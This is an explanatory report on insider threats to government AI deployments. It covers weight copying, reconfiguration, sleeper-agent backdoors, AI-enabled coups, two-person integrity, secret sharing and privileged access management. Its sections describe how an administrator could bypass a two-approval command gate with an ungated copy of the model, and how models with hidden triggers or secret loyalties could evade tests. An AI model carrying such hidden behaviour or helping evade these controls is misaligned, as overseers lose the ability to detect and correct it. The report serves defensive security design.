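# Two-person integrity, privileged access management and continuous evaluation for administrators of government AI

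## What can an administrator of a government AI system do?

Governments use two-person integrity, privileged access management and continuous evaluation to restrain trusted staff, especially people who handle cryptographic keys or run classified computer networks. Under two-person integrity, no one may be alone with protected material, so that each of two authorised people can detect misuse by the other. Privileged access management systems hold administrators' credentials, grant them on request and record their use. Continuous evaluation replaces a review every several years with ongoing automated checks of records on people who hold security clearances. Government agencies now also run large AI models, and the people who keep them running have powers much like those of a key custodian or a network administrator.

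An administrator here is anyone whose access lets them maintain, configure or run an AI system rather than only use it. This includes a civil servant in the agency's own IT department, an engineer at the cloud company whose data centre houses the system, and an employee of the company that built the model. An analyst who types questions into the system is only a user. Rules about who may give an AI system orders constrain users, but administrators work on the mechanisms that enforce those rules.

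### Weights, deployments and instances

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a set of very large files of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting it until its answers are useful. The weights hold everything the model learned. Anyone who can read the files can copy them, and the copy works exactly as well as the original on any computers powerful enough to run it.

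Officials always use a model as part of a deployment, which also includes the instructions, filters, permissions and logging that an agency runs it with. The instructions are standing text that the model receives before every request. Filters screen inputs and outputs, permissions determine which databases and tools the model can reach, and logs record who asked for what. An instance is one running copy of the model. Thousands of instances can run from one set of weights at the same time, and they can belong to different deployments.

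How a government model behaves therefore depends on two layers, and people with the right access can change either. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partner companies fixed the problem. For national-security customers, Anthropic built separate models, Claude Gov, and trained them to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse to handle. Both adjustments were legitimate, and they show that a model's refusals depend on choices people make.

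### Copying, reconfiguring, launching

An administrator can copy the model's weights. An engineer who makes backups in a data centre, for example, can read the disks that store the weights and could copy the files to her own server. The original would keep running and its users would notice nothing. Her copy would have no filters, permission checks or logs, since those were part of the deployment. It would keep whatever caution the developers trained into the weights, but she could train that away too. Many people may be in her position. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the long list of cloud regions where customers can use Claude that the weights sit in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. That inference is about the commercial service, and classified networks may well have far fewer sites. To guard against such copying, AI companies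 limit outbound traffic and require two-party authorisation, both of which Anthropic listed among its security measures in 2025.

An administrator can also reconfigure the deployment without moving the weights, by rewriting the instructions, loosening a filter, widening the permissions or switching off the logging. Another way to reconfigure it is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and then replace the old weights with the new ones.

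When the Pentagon was using Claude in early 2026, the model had no connection to "effectors", the systems that turn a command into an event such as a weapon firing. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Engineers had set that limit by deciding what to connect. An administrator with the right to add connections could give the same model a tool for sending commands, then edit the logging so that the change left little trace. Kahn called the process of changing software inside the Pentagon "excruciating", with even an office suite taking months to install, but most of that time goes on reviews and approvals. A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on secure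 military networks, told the magazine that swapping one model for another is simple. An administrator who skipped the approvals could therefore make a change quickly.

Administrators can misuse the power to launch instances, though it looks the most innocent of the three because they use it every day when demand rises. Suppose an administrator at a tax authority starts five hundred extra instances and sets them to read the files of a minister's political opponents. Every instance may be an exact copy of the approved deployment, with every filter in place, but nobody approved the number or the purpose. The same job would once have needed many officials, any of whom might have refused or told others about it.

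### Why a two-signature rule on commands is not enough

A natural safeguard for dangerous uses of AI is to require two officials to approve them. Suppose an agency does this for any order to break into a foreign computer network. Software in the deployment holds the order until both officials have entered their approval, then passes it to the model.

One administrator now copies the weights to a spare server, starts an instance without the software that checks for the two officials' approval, and types the order without involving either of them. Nobody has forged an approval, and the logs of the official deployment contain no trace of the order because it was never sent there. The administrator could also bypass the check more quickly by deleting it from the configuration for ten minutes, or by starting a second instance from a configuration that predates it. A rule about commands works only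 if it covers every copy of the model that could receive one, and the administrator controls how many copies exist.

The ungated copy may be unable to act on other systems. If a missile battery or payment network requires two approvals of its own, a rogue copy has no more authority to act alone than a rogue clerk would. A separate check at the point of action is therefore valuable, but much less so where the model's output is itself dangerous, such as a plan, attack software, or a list of names drawn from surveillance data that the administrator already holds.

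### Who holds these powers on the Pentagon's networks

Who the administrators are depends on how the company and the government divide the work, and the two best-documented American arrangements divide it quite differently.

The evidence on Anthropic's government system, Claude Gov, comes mostly from litigation. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used it since March 2025. In early 2026 the two sides clashed over Anthropic's refusal to permit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, partly on the grounds that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. If that had been right, Anthropic's engineers would have been the most powerful administrators on the network.

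Anthropic denied having any such access in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington. The company told the court that a deployed model is "static", meaning that it does not change on its own and Anthropic cannot push changes the Department has not approved. According to the brief, Anthropic staff cannot log in to a Department system to modify or disable a running model, and there is no back door or remote kill switch. The brief adds that cleared Anthropic engineers could get access to a deployed model only if the Department let them in, and only under its oversight. The government had filed a declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

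Anthropic's brief is advocacy, but in August a court hearing a parallel case agreed with the company on the technical question. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back-door access to deployed models, and noted that the government had backed away from the claim that it did. According to the court, Anthropic could not see the prompts that military users entered. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. The ban on certain uses was contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

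According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, Anthropic could supply an update only with the approval of both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. The report is based on sworn evidence that Thiyagu Ramasamy gave for Anthropic, and the passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* supports it. Ramasamy explained that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it and has to make a new version. Reviewers from the cloud provider and the Department then inspect and approve that version, and the customer confirms that it works before the old one is retired. Anthropic mentioned only the government's approval in its brief. The District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that cloud providers and the Department both test each new model before it goes into operation,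 and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests.

This is already a kind of two-party control, with organisations in place of individuals, but it governs only the arrival of new weights from Anthropic. It does not by itself stop someone inside the network from copying the weights already there, or from rewriting the instructions and permissions around them. Under this arrangement, those powers lay with the staff of the Department, its contractors and its cloud provider. Anthropic kept its power over the model before deployment. It acknowledged that it could influence a model's operation at that stage, and the fear that it might manipulate Claude's design persuaded a divided appeals court to let the designation stand in September, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

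OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and kept much more control for itself. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates the safety stack, the layer of filters and checks around the model, and has full discretion over it. It also runs and updates classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden uses, so that it can verify independently that its red lines are not crossed. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The cloud-only term also has a security benefit that OpenAI did not dwell on, since a model installed on a device in the field is another copy of the weights that someone could take.

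OpenAI's description has not been tested in litigation, as Anthropic's was. It is the company's summary of its own contract, published within days of signing and written largely in the future tense. OpenAI did not specify exactly what its cleared staff can see and alter, or whether the Department must approve changes to the classifiers. Still, the description is clear enough to show that OpenAI's staff can reconfigure at least the safety layer of a live classified deployment, which Anthropic's staff could not do.

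Neither arrangement is clearly safer, because the answer depends on whom one expects to misbehave. Anthropic's arrangement kept the company's employees from being able to tamper with a running system, but this also left the company unable to notice if a government administrator did so. OpenAI's allows a second organisation to notice tampering, but increases the number of insiders.

### The thief, the saboteur and the member of a faction

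Insiders who misbehave have different goals, and those goals determine which powers they need. The law that the Pentagon invoked in the Washington case defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate the system. That definition covers two familiar types, the saboteur and the spy.

An administrator who is a spy or thief wants to copy the AI system's weights, and one successful copy is enough. Such an administrator does not want to disturb the official deployment, since that would bring investigators, and may have left the job by the time anyone looks. No one can recall a stolen copy, so a control that detects the theft a week later has mostly failed.

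A saboteur wants the official system to fail or to mislead the people who rely on it, preferably at a moment the saboteur chooses. The natural way to do this is to reconfigure the system. A saboteur at the AI company could also act earlier, by training a hidden behaviour into the weights before delivery. The Department's tests are meant to catch this by comparing a new model's answers to realistic prompts with baselines and with human responses. But a model that behaves normally until some trigger appears could pass them, and researchers have built such "sleeper agents" as demonstrations. Anthropic argued in its own defence that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's contract terms without objection and done the damage in secret. Similarly, a determined insider, meaning a person with authorised access who plans to abuse it and adapts to the controls, will not draw attention by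 complaining in meetings.

The third figure is a member of a faction seeking power, who wants the AI system to work perfectly for people who have no right to command it. This figure hardly appears in the statute, whose drafters had Russian software and Chinese telecommunications equipment in mind. Unlike a thief, who needs access once, a faction needs it for as long as its project lasts, along with computing capacity and some way of hiding the instances it runs. Controls designed around a lone traitor work poorly against a faction, because the colleague whose presence should deter abuse may belong to it, and so may the supervisor who reads the logs.

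### The argument that a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for worrying about factions. It starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to keep the economy going, and cannot rule if enough of them refuse to obey. If AI systems could do all of this work, these refusals would no longer matter, and a handful of people, or even one, could take over a state, including an established democracy.

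They describe three ways it could happen. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI project might build in a secret loyalty, which each generation of models then passes on as it helps design the next. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to AI abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. The administrator's powers play a part in all three. Training and instructions determine whom a model obeys, building in a secret loyalty is sabotage with a political purpose, and exclusive access becomes formidable once its holders can launch as many instances as they like.

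Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, these chips would perform roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI system, each working around the clock. Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about the brain, and even a million copies would be comparable in number to a large army.

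Davidson and colleagues say explicitly that their argument is about future systems. All three routes need AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. It would have to surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and be able to control robots that could replace soldiers. The first two routes also require governments and armed forces to have deployed such systems. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge broad disagreement about timing. They cite company heads who expected human-level AI within a few years, and a 2023 survey of researchers whose median dates ran from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. They do not estimate how many people would attempt a coup if they could. They argue that if such systems arrive and a few people control them, seizing power will no longer require many people's cooperation, and society will lose the protection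 that this requirement provided.

Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and company executives the most likely plotters. Few of them could copy a model's weights or reconfigure a deployment themselves. Until AI systems administer one another, the plotters would need an administrator to do it for them, and that person could refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the security around models without guardrails to be strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders.

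Forethought's later and more practical *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and argues that unconstrained or personally loyal AI would remove that kind of check. It also argues that AI in surveillance, policing and the military can weaken the checks on a government even well short of a coup, and that AI companies are badly placed to intervene because their contracts often forbid them to retain any data about how the government uses their models. It proposes, among other measures, comprehensive logs of government AI use, which would count as federal records, and a requirement that several people authorise the use of autonomous weapons. Both measures would depend on administrators, who keep the logs and maintain the software that checks the authorisations.

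## How does two-person integrity protect cryptographic keys?

A cryptographic key is a secret string of digits that determines how a cipher scrambles a message. On a military radio network, every station loads the same key for the same period, and an eavesdropper with a copy can read everything the network sends until the key changes. Enemies tend to obtain cipher machines eventually, so the secrecy of the messages depends on keeping the keys secret. A thief can steal a key, like model weights, by copying it and leaving the original in place.

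The American armed services reserve two-person integrity for Top Secret keys. Losing one can expose all the information it protects, and foreign intelligence services treat these keys as priority targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020). Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), keys classified Secret or lower need a second person only if a local or superior command requires one.

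### From delivery to destruction

The services' procedures for handling a Top Secret key differ in detail but are similar enough to describe as one sequence. Suppose the key arrives at a base as a roll of paper tape in a canister, with one segment for each day. Two people take delivery and compare the contents with the transfer form. If the package includes an unsealed codebook, they check that no page is missing. If the key arrives electronically instead, in a handheld loader called a fill device, they check that every key on the list is there. Both then sign.

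The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) required users to take inventory by sight, matching each item's title, edition, serial number and quantity against a daily or shift checklist. The Air Force also kept stocks small, normally issuing no more than a month's supply, and no earlier than ten working days before the key came into use.

The canister goes into a safe whose lock needs two combinations, A and B. No manager may know both combinations to the same safe, and the U.S. Navy also forbids one person to change both or to test both after a change. A locksmith may prepare the lock, but someone with authorised access to each combination must choose and enter it. If one person learns both, the command changes them, counts everything in the safe and reports a security incident.

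The emergency records of the combinations are a weakness in this arrangement. The command wraps each written combination in aluminium foil and seals it in its own envelope. But the envelopes may be kept together in a container with a single lock, and the Navy does not require two people to handle them, so one person who can open the container could get both combinations. Broken seals would reveal this afterwards, and the Navy requires an inspection of the envelopes at least once a month, but by then the intruder may have had weeks to photograph the safe's contents.

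To use the key, the A and B holders open the safe together. Until they lock the key away again, at least two authorised people must keep each other and the key in constant view. The U.S. Army requires a no-lone zone, a room that nobody may occupy alone and where those present stay in sight of one another. Once the key is inside a cipher machine, the U.S. Navy accepts some substitutes for a second person in the room, such as a steel cage with two locks or a camera that somebody watches continuously. It waives the two-person rule for machines from which nobody can extract the key.

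A used key is still worth stealing because an adversary may have recorded the messages it protected. Two people therefore destroy it, normally within 12 hours of the end of its period of use, and sign a report. As an exception, the Navy lets one manager delete electronic keys from its key-management computer without a witness, because the system records who deleted them. That record can replace a witness only if the manager cannot edit it.

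If anyone is ever alone with the key, the command must report the lapse even if nothing is missing. When there is substantial evidence that a key has leaked, the authority responsible for it normally orders everyone to switch early to a new one. The switch can cut off units that have no replacement, so an Army commander may decide to keep using the compromised key for a while. Army auditors inspect each account every two years, usually with about 45 days' notice.

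The Navy exempts tactical units on operations and exercises from the rule, and the Army lets commanders modify it in combat zones. An Army account that is short of fully trained managers may also use "two-person integrity-only" staff, who have the clearance but have not completed the training. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, under which each person must be able to detect an incorrect procedure. An untrained colleague would probably notice someone pocketing a canister, but might well watch a manager export an extra key without realizing anything was wrong. The evidence on how often even trained people notice misuse is mixed.

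### The stricter rule for nuclear authenticators

Armed forces use sealed authenticators to check that a nuclear order is genuine. These are under two-person control, a term people often use loosely to mean two-person integrity. The U.S. Navy leaves them out of its key-management manual and refers holders to an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even the Navy office that keeps the central records of keys has no authority to tell a command how to dispose of the authenticators.

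The US government's glossary of security terms defines two-person control as continuous surveillance and control of the material by at least two authorised people. Each must be able to detect a wrong procedure, as under two-person integrity, but must also be familiar with the security and safety requirements, a standard the Army's untrained stand-in would have trouble meeting. Two-person control emphasises having two competent people in charge of the material, while two-person integrity emphasises preventing one person from having access alone.

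### John Walker and the two-person rule

John Walker, who joined the Navy as a radioman in 1955, is the spy most closely associated with the tightening of these rules. He sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, and the FBI did not arrest him until May 1985. His ring included his brother Arthur, his son Michael and his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist with access to cryptographic material. *Command and Control Security* (Unkenholz, 1989) reports that KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko said the ring's material let the Soviets decipher "millions" of secret American messages.

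Unkenholz blamed the administration of personnel security, not the cipher equipment, which had worked as designed. Screening certainly failed. While serving on a submarine, Walker passed the Personnel Reliability Program, a psychological evaluation for people with access to nuclear weapons (USNI News, 2014). But poor screening does not explain why he could do so much damage once he had the job.

Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote a master's thesis on the system that broadcast operational orders to Navy ships. In the abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), she asked why the system was defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone". Part of her answer was that far too many people had access to the keys (reproduced in Whitecaps, 2005). She also found that the audits of the time could not have detected illicit copying, even in theory. Auditors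 count pages, and photographing a page does not change the count.

Some two-person rules already existed when Walker was spying. Two witnesses had to sign a certificate whenever anyone destroyed Top Secret information, but many parts of the Defense Department ignored this, according to the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices' *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985). The Department had also required formal authorisation for everyone who handled cryptographic material. By 1975 that programme covered hundreds of thousands of people, and the Department dropped it that year because the paperwork seemed to outweigh the benefit. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported in June 1985 that the Navy's first response to the arrests was to strictly enforce an existing rule that two people be present when secret documents were destroyed.

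Having a second person witness the destruction of keys would have done little to stop Walker, because he could copy a key while it was in force, put the original back, and let two honest people destroy it on schedule. Stopping him would have required a second person in the room for the whole of the key's life, and the rules moved in that direction after his arrest. In November 1985 the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices recommended a general policy, open to waivers, that nobody should work alone where Top Secret material was used or stored. One of its options for controlling photocopiers was to have two people present when anyone copied classified papers. It also recommended a new, narrower authorisation programme for people with extensive access to cryptographic material, who would have to agree to take a lie-detector test if asked.

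By November 1997 the U.S. Air Force was applying two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generated them. These documents place the general change between the two dates, although individual commands may have had such a rule earlier. A former serviceman who commented on a post by Schneier (2005) dated the change more precisely. He remembered that cryptographic material began to require "two-person control" after Walker's arrest, and that commands divided everyone into two groups, which created "a scheduling nightmare". This is one man's memory twenty years later, but a safe with A and B combinations would require two such groups.

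Two-person integrity fails if both people are spies. A safe with two combinations would not have protected the keys if Walker had held one and Whitworth the other. But the two men got at the keys separately. Walker copied them himself while he was in the Navy, and relied on Whitworth's access after he retired. An honest colleague in the room would therefore have been a serious obstacle to either man. Walker did recruit a friend, a brother and a son, however, and a two-person rule would have given him every reason to try to recruit the man on his shift. Changing the pairings often makes this harder, because a spy then has to approach several colleagues, any of whom might report him.

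### Dividing a key with arithmetic

A safe with two combinations prevents one person from getting to a key alone, but once the safe is open, either of the two people can read the whole key. Digital keys allow a further protection that security engineers call split knowledge, in which neither person ever knows the whole key.

A key can be split between two people by giving the first a random number as long as the key, and the second the result of combining that number with the key digit by digit. Neither person can learn anything about the key from their number alone. Cutting the key in half is less secure. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but someone who holds half the digits has only 2⁶⁴ left to search, a huge job but a conceivable one for a rich government.

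The drawback is that both people must be present every time, and if either loses their number, the key is lost. Organisations therefore often prefer a quorum, in which any m out of n keyholders can act. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to build one, based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a slope at random, in this case 5, and uses the line

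f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Nobody receives that point. The three keyholders receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 instead:

- f(1) = 7 + 5 = 12
- f(2) = 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 5

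Now the second keyholder is ill, and the first and third want to recover the secret. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −7, which equals 10 modulo 17. Dividing by the two steps between them gives a slope of 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

The first keyholder cannot recover the secret alone. She knows only that the line has height 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12; if it were 3, the slope would be 9; and if it were 16, the slope would be −4, which is 13 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits her share with exactly one slope, and because the dealer chose the slope at random, she has no reason to favour any of them. She knows no more about the secret than she did before she received her share, and no amount of computing power would change that.

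The same holds for the other two shares. This depends on 17 being prime, which guarantees that every division has exactly one answer. Real systems use an enormous prime instead of 17, and they replace the line with a curve when they need a larger quorum. For example, it takes at least three keyholders to determine a parabola.

### Where the shares come together

Shamir's arithmetic protects the secret only while the shares are apart. Suppose the first and third keyholders meet and type 12 and 5 into the third keyholder's laptop. The laptop now contains the secret, 7, and so does anything that copies its memory. The third keyholder can save the secret and use it later without a quorum, and the other two have no way of knowing. The dealer is an even bigger problem, since whoever chose the line knew the secret and all three shares from the start. Splitting a key therefore achieves little if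 a single administrator controls the machine that creates it or the machine that reassembles it.

Two-person integrity for keys usually relies on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that generates keys internally and uses them on request. It is designed never to release a key in readable form, and many models erase their keys if someone breaks into the case. Once enough keyholders have presented their smart cards, the module will sign or decrypt something for them without revealing the key. The Navy's waiver for cipher machines whose keys cannot be extracted follows the same logic. In some newer schemes, each keyholder's device computes part of a signature, so the whole key never has to exist anywhere.

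A module of this kind will sign whatever a valid quorum gives it, so the people present have to check what they are approving. The internet's root-key ceremony shows how much work that takes. Computers use the domain name system to turn names into numerical addresses, and since 2010 its top level, the root, has carried digital signatures that expose forged answers. All these signatures depend on one key, which ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia.

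About four times a year, ICANN staff and outside volunteers gather at one of the sites. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must take part. Each volunteer has the metal key to a deposit box containing smart cards. The modules and the deposit boxes are in separate safes, which different staff members open. The participants follow a published script on camera. They check serial numbers and tamper-evident bags, and start a laptop that has no hard disk. They also compare the fingerprint of the file to be signed with the one read out by Verisign, the company that maintains the root. The module signs the next few months' working keys only after these checks.

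The smart cards in this ceremony authorise the module and do not contain pieces of the root key. For disaster recovery, ICANN's original design also gave shares to seven other volunteers, any five of whom could unlock the encrypted backups. The cards therefore enforce a quorum for using the key, while the shares enforce one for recovering it. If an organisation protects only one of these processes, someone could bypass the quorum by using the other.

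ICANN had to make an exception to its own rule in April 2020, when the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Several of them sent their metal keys to ICANN staff and followed the ceremony by video. For that session, one organisation's staff physically held everything that the quorum normally keeps apart, and the main protection was that outsiders were watching. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three so that they would not have to repeat the arrangement soon. This seems reasonable for an emergency, but it depended on a published plan and on observers who knew the script well enough to object.

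### Why keys suit the rule

All this effort is manageable because keys are small and people seldom handle them. A modern key may be only 32 bytes long, so it fits on a piece of tape or inside a sealed module, and two people can keep all of it in view. Most of the time it sits in a safe or a machine where nobody needs to touch it. The root key comes out for only a few hours a year, so assembling witnesses takes little effort. Even the brief daily handling of Navy keys apparently caused the scheduling trouble that the former serviceman remembered.

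Keys are also easy to count. Each has a title, an edition and a serial number, so two people with a checklist can find out in minutes whether an original is missing. A count cannot reveal whether someone has copied a key, so a second person must be present whenever anyone takes one out. Military keys expire quickly, so a spy who photographs today's key can read today's messages but must get past a colleague again to copy tomorrow's. Model weights do not expire in this way, and servers use them continuously.

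## How does privileged access management limit an administrator?

Under privileged access management, administrators have no special powers most of the time and receive them temporarily when a job requires it. Few agencies could afford to have a second person watch all of an administrator's work, because the computers that run an AI system need frequent attention. Someone has to install updates, replace failed disks and investigate login failures, sometimes in the middle of the night.

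Just-in-time access gives an administrator elevated rights for one task and removes them automatically after a set time. Many organisations still use an older arrangement, standing privilege, in which an account holds elevated rights all the time. An administrator with standing privilege can log in on a Sunday and read any file on the server, and so can anyone who steals her password.

### One request from start to finish

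Suppose a server that runs a pensions agency's AI model is almost out of disk space, and an administrator needs elevated rights to delete old temporary files. She starts in the ordinary account she uses for email. That account cannot change anything on the server, so an attacker who takes it over through a malicious attachment cannot use it to change the server.

She then logs in to the access system with a password and a hardware key, a small device that she plugs into her computer. The access system sends a random challenge, the device signs it using a secret number that never leaves the device, and the system checks the signature, so a thief who has only her password cannot log in. The signature also depends on the address of the website that asked for it, so the access system would reject a signature collected by a fake login page.

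Next she names the server, the rights she wants and how long she needs them, and gives a reason. The reason is usually a ticket number from the agency's fault-tracking system. Ideally another person or a monitoring program opened the ticket, so that a reviewer can later confirm that the disk really was filling up. If administrators write their own tickets, the stated reason is much less reliable.

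Software can approve routine requests by rule, for example if the ticket is open and the administrator is on duty. For riskier work, a colleague or supervisor has to agree. That person approves the purpose of the work but not the particular commands. An approver who reads "disk full, two hours" cannot know what the administrator will type once she has access.

The access system now creates a credential that works only on that server and expires after two hours. Often she never sees it, because she connects to a gateway that logs in to the server for her. She then has no password to write down or try from another computer. Engineers call this a brokered session. Because everything she does passes through the gateway, it can record her keystrokes and screen, and a security officer can watch live and cut the connection. The agency also has to close or guard any direct connections to the server,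 such as a keyboard in the data centre, because she could use them to work unrecorded.

The credential stops working after two hours, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the same reasoning in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, its catalogue of security measures for government agencies. Under one control, software removes or disables a temporary account after a fixed period, rather than when the administrator chooses.

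The changes the administrator made with the credential remain after it expires. In two hours she could have created a second account, or scheduled a program to run at midnight with full rights. The agency therefore needs to record every new account automatically, a control that NIST's catalogue also includes, and have someone read the records.

Finally, a reviewer compares the recording with the ticket. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) requires staff to review audit records at least once a week on American national security systems, which include classified networks. A weekly review is soon enough to discover a loosened filter but too late to stop a theft of model weights. Reviewers also have more footage than they can watch, so they tend to sample it or use software to flag unusual events, such as a very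 large file transfer.

### Limiting what the rights cover

The time limit works together with least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the rights its task requires. Our administrator needs to delete temporary files, so her grant should not let her read the weights or switch off the logging. This is hard because on most servers a full administrator can read and change everything, and engineers can grant less only if they have already packaged the task as a separate command. Agencies that have not done this work end up granting full control for two hours, even when the administrator only needs to empty one folder.

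Separation of duties divides a dangerous process among people with different jobs. One engineer might write a change to the AI system's configuration, another install it, and a third look after the logs. Under dual authorisation, two people approve the same command. Small teams find separation difficult because they have too few people. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* allows a small organisation to substitute more frequent auditing, training or stronger screening of staff. An agency with only three or four people who understand its AI servers may well want to use that exception, but each of them would then hold a lot of power.

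An agency can also reduce the number of people with elevated rights, as the National Security Agency set out to do after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

### How much exposure does the time limit remove?

Suppose the pensions agency has twenty administrators with standing privilege. Every hour of the year, each of their accounts could do serious damage in the wrong hands:

20 accounts × 24 hours × 365 days = 175,200 account-hours a year

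The agency then switches to just-in-time access, and each administrator receives four two-hour grants a month:

20 accounts × 4 grants × 2 hours × 12 months = 1,920 account-hours a year

That is about 1.1 percent of the original exposure. A thief who breaks into one of these accounts at a random moment will almost always find it has no special rights. To get them, the thief would need the hardware key and a plausible reason, and might also have to deceive an approver. Each attempt could alert the account's owner.

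The figure makes the system look more secure than it is. An intruder who controls an administrator's laptop can wait for her next grant and use the session she opens. With 48 grants a year, she opens a session every seven or eight days, so the intruder waits less than four days on average if the grants are evenly spaced. The agency gets a few days to notice the intruder and a recording of what happened.

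The calculation also counts only people. Backup software, monitoring tools and update services have their own accounts, which often need elevated rights around the clock. Five such accounts with standing privilege would add 43,800 account-hours, more than twenty times the administrators' new total. An agency that puts its staff on two-hour grants but ignores these accounts leaves most of the exposure in place.

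The reduction to 1.1 percent gives much less protection against a determined insider, because she can choose when to act. She has 48 grants a year and may need only one, since two hours is enough to switch off a filter or start copying files. She owns the hardware key, knows which reasons her colleagues accept, and can wait for a real fault on the right server, when her request will look exactly like an honest one.

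Just-in-time access makes it harder for an administrator to abuse her access. She has to put her name and a reason on record before she acts, and she gets rights over one server instead of all of them. Someone may also be watching the session. These measures should deter an administrator who wants to keep her job, but they would matter less to a spy who plans to be abroad before anyone reviews the recording. They hinder a faction more, because its members have to keep requesting access and each request gives someone another chance to question it, unless the approvers also belong to the faction.

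### Emergencies

Organisations keep a break-glass route for times when the approver is asleep or the access system has failed. This route skips normal approval and raises an alarm. It is named after fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass.

NIST distinguishes two kinds of account that can serve this purpose. An agency activates an emergency account during a crisis, possibly without the usual authorisation, and the account should expire automatically. An account of last resort is a local login for use when, for example, the network fails. It never expires, so it is a form of standing privilege that the agency has to protect by other means, such as splitting the password between two sealed envelopes in different safes.

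The Committee on National Security Systems requires agencies to disable emergency accounts within 72 hours, which is much longer than a two-hour grant. If the pensions agency opened one emergency account a month and left it active for the full 72 hours, it would add 864 account-hours of its least supervised access a year, equal to 45 percent of all the routine access by its twenty administrators.

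Emergency access easily becomes routine because it is quicker than asking for approval. Agencies usually guard against this by making each use conspicuous and a little inconvenient. An alarm alerts people outside the administrator's team, the administrator has to explain the use in writing the next day, and the agency changes the password before anyone can use it again. Managers should also count the uses and look for patterns. If administrators use emergency access every month because nobody answers requests at night, the agency needs an approver on the night shift. Punishing the administrators would be a mistake, because the next one might hesitate during a real outage.

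None of this fully protects against a saboteur, who may be able to cause the emergency that justifies her access. Reviewers therefore have to investigate what caused the outage as well as what she did to fix it.

### What American rules require

NIST's catalogue contains hundreds of security measures, called controls, and no agency has to adopt all of them. An agency first rates the harm a system failure could cause as low, moderate or high. It then takes the baseline for that rating, which is a standard list of controls, and adds or removes controls with a written justification. National security systems follow separate baselines, which the Committee on National Security Systems built on NIST's. These use a separate rating for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

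Each control has a code. AC stands for access control, AU for auditing, CM for configuration management and CP for contingency planning. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a basic control. The controls that bear most directly on administrators are these:

| Control | What it covers | NIST baselines | National security baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | Moderate and high | All levels of confidentiality and integrity |
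| AC-6 | Least privilege | Moderate and high | All levels of confidentiality and integrity |
| AC-2(6) | Privileges that change as needs change | None | None |
| AC-3(10) | Audited override of access controls | None | None |
| AU-14 | Recording of user sessions | None | All levels of confidentiality and integrity |
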